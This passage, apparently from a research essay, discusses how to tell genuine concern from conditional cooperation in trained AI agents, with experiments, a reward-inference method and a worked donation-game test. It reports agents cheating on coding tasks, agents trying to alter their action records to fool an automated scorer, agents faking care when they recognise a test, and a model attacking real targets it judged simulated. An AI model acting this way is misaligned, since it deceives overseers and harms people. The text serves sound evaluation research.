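Protection is much weaker when the new reward directly opposes the disposition. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, to follow a constitution of five rules, including one to avoid harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised in a particular way. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82 percent of such requests, compared with 60 percent for the models trained on the constitution. After 120 steps, they differed little. The delay was about as long for a model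 whose constitution left out the rule against harm, so that rule didn't cause it.

In models with a constitution, 92 percent of harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34 percent in the original model. An agent can thus keep talking about its values while training changes what it does. Some of the disposition persisted where the new reward didn't oppose it. After learning to cheat on coding tasks, models with a constitution still cheated about half as often as the original on a set of written tasks.

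Khursheed and colleagues used one small model and deliberately artificial rewards. More importantly for selected agents, all these models got their good conduct from human text and rewards that people designed. A more direct experiment would take agents that evolved to cooperate, train them on ordinary work, and measure how long the cooperation lasts.

### Telling concern from conditional cooperation

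Five changes to the environment can help distinguish terminal concern from cooperation that depends on getting something in return, though none rules out every other explanation.

Removing the observer should stop help that depends on reputation, but only if the agent believes that nobody is watching. In the July incident, at least a fifth of the agents METR examined were interested in altering the record of their actions but didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning, apparently because they thought the automated scorer wouldn't read it. Their concealment was aimed at the scorer, the observer they had in mind. Greenblatt adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

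To test whether an agent cooperates only for a return, researchers can announce the last round, which removes future returns, or make its partner powerless, which removes returns in every round. An agent that has never seen a game end or a partner fail to respond may pass both tests out of habit, so researchers should first check that it can predict what a selfish player would do.

Researchers can measure how much an agent will sacrifice to help by increasing the sacrifice required until it stops helping. Refusing a large sacrifice doesn't prove indifference, because an agent with mild concern might refuse it too.

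To reverse the selection, the researchers first change the environment so that helping no longer benefits the helper, while keeping the agents' weights fixed. A conditional cooperator that understands the change stops helping at once. The researchers then resume copying agents, now favoring those that refuse to help. Caring agents will gradually die out, but so will agents with a fixed habit of helping, so a slow decline shows only that the disposition was inherited.

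### Estimating the weight from behavior

Instead of designing a special situation, researchers can try to work backward from ordinary behavior. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that agent $i$ in a group of $n$ acts on the reward

$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k.$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's own reward (what it wants for itself), and $\lambda_i$ is the weight it puts on the average of the others' own rewards. The weight is 0 for a selfish agent, 1 for an agent that values that average as much as its own reward, and negative for an agent that wants others to do badly. The task is to infer both $r_i$ and $\lambda_i$ from the agent's actions.

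Observing an agent in one group isn't enough to tell why it cooperates. An agent that cleans the river in Cleanup may want its neighbors to eat, or it may just like cleaning. Moving it to a group that has no use for apples should distinguish the two, because it would keep cleaning only if it likes cleaning. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that even when the weights are known, an agent's own wants remain ambiguous if it is always in the same group. Observing every agent in two sufficiently different groups removes the ambiguity, except for a constant that doesn't affect choices. If the groups are pairs, three agents can be enough, because they form three different pairs and each agent is in two of them.

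The method rests on three assumptions about the agents.

- They know what the others want. An agent that cares about a person but misunderstands what the person wants could look indifferent.
- Their weight is the same toward everyone. This fails for an agent that cares about other agents and ignores people. If researchers observe it only among agents and estimate a weight of 0.8, they will wrongly predict that it helps people.
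- What an agent wants for itself depends only on its own action and the state of the game.

Researchers also need an assumption about how well agents pursue their goals. One version of the method assumes that agents choose better actions more often, according to a fixed formula. The other estimates how the agents behave, then looks for rewards that would make this behavior reasonably good. It needs only a rough expectation of how good the behavior is. Villin and Dimitrakakis report accurate estimates in randomly generated games. They also tested the method in a cooking game with antisocial chefs.

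A positive estimated weight on a partner's welfare doesn't by itself show why an agent helps. If the agent helps in order to protect its reputation, and the researchers' description of the game leaves reputation out, the estimate will count the help as altruism. A partly Kantian agent can also receive a positive weight, although it doesn't value its partner's welfare.

### A worked test

Suppose an agent selected in the donation game has a person as its partner. The agent can give up $c$ points to provide something worth 3 points to the person. In the ordinary condition, the person helps in the next round if the agent helped in this one. The person loses 1 point by helping, and the agent gains 3. The researchers vary $c$ and record the value at which the agent stops helping.

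A conditional cooperator counts only its own points, while a caring agent also counts the person's points at half the value of its own. In the ordinary condition, a caring agent that helps loses $c$ and later gains 3, while the person gains 3 and later loses 1, so helping is worth $3 - c + 0.5 \times 2 = 4 - c$ to the agent. If the person gives nothing back, helping is worth $0.5 \times 3 - c$.

| Condition | The conditional cooperator helps | The caring agent helps |
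|---|---|---|
| The person can return the help | if $c$ is below 3 | if $c$ is below 4 |
| This is the announced last round | never | if $c$ is below 1.5 |
| The person can never return help | never | if $c$ is below 1.5 |
| Nobody will learn that the agent helped | never | if $c$ is below 1.5 |
| It is the last round, and the help is useless to the person | never | never |

Both agents help in the ordinary condition at the usual cost of 1, so their records from selection would look the same. Their behavior differs once helping brings no return. The condition in the last row identifies an agent that helps from habit, because such an agent would keep giving even when the gift is worthless. Doubling the benefit in the last round is a further check, since the caring agent's limit should double to 3.

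The researchers then repeat the test with another agent as the partner. If the agent stops helping at 1.5 with agents and at 0.3 with people, its weights are 0.5 and 0.1. At the usual cost, it would help other agents and refuse people. Repeating both tests after further training would show whether either weight had changed.

### When the agent recognizes the test

A conditional cooperator that recognizes the test has a reason to imitate the caring agent, because passing may affect whether engineers deploy or retrain it. Suppose it recognizes the last-round test 90 percent of the time and helps only then. Since a caring agent always helps, seeing the agent help once raises the odds that it cares by a factor of only 1.11. If it recognized the test 5 percent of the time, the same observation would raise the odds by a factor of 20. More trials add little evidence if an agent that recognizes one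 of them recognizes them all.

A refusal is more informative, since an agent trying to look caring would have helped.

One remedy is to draw situations from real use. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations in Jagadeesh and colleagues' study drew on real user traffic. The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 14 of them, but its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 on the other 37. The model may behave better when a situation looks like a test, or those 16 evaluations may have been harder to improve on. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't rule out the first explanation.

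Agents can also mistake real situations for simulated ones. Khursheed and colleagues cite an incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets because its own reasoning had led it to conclude that they were simulated.
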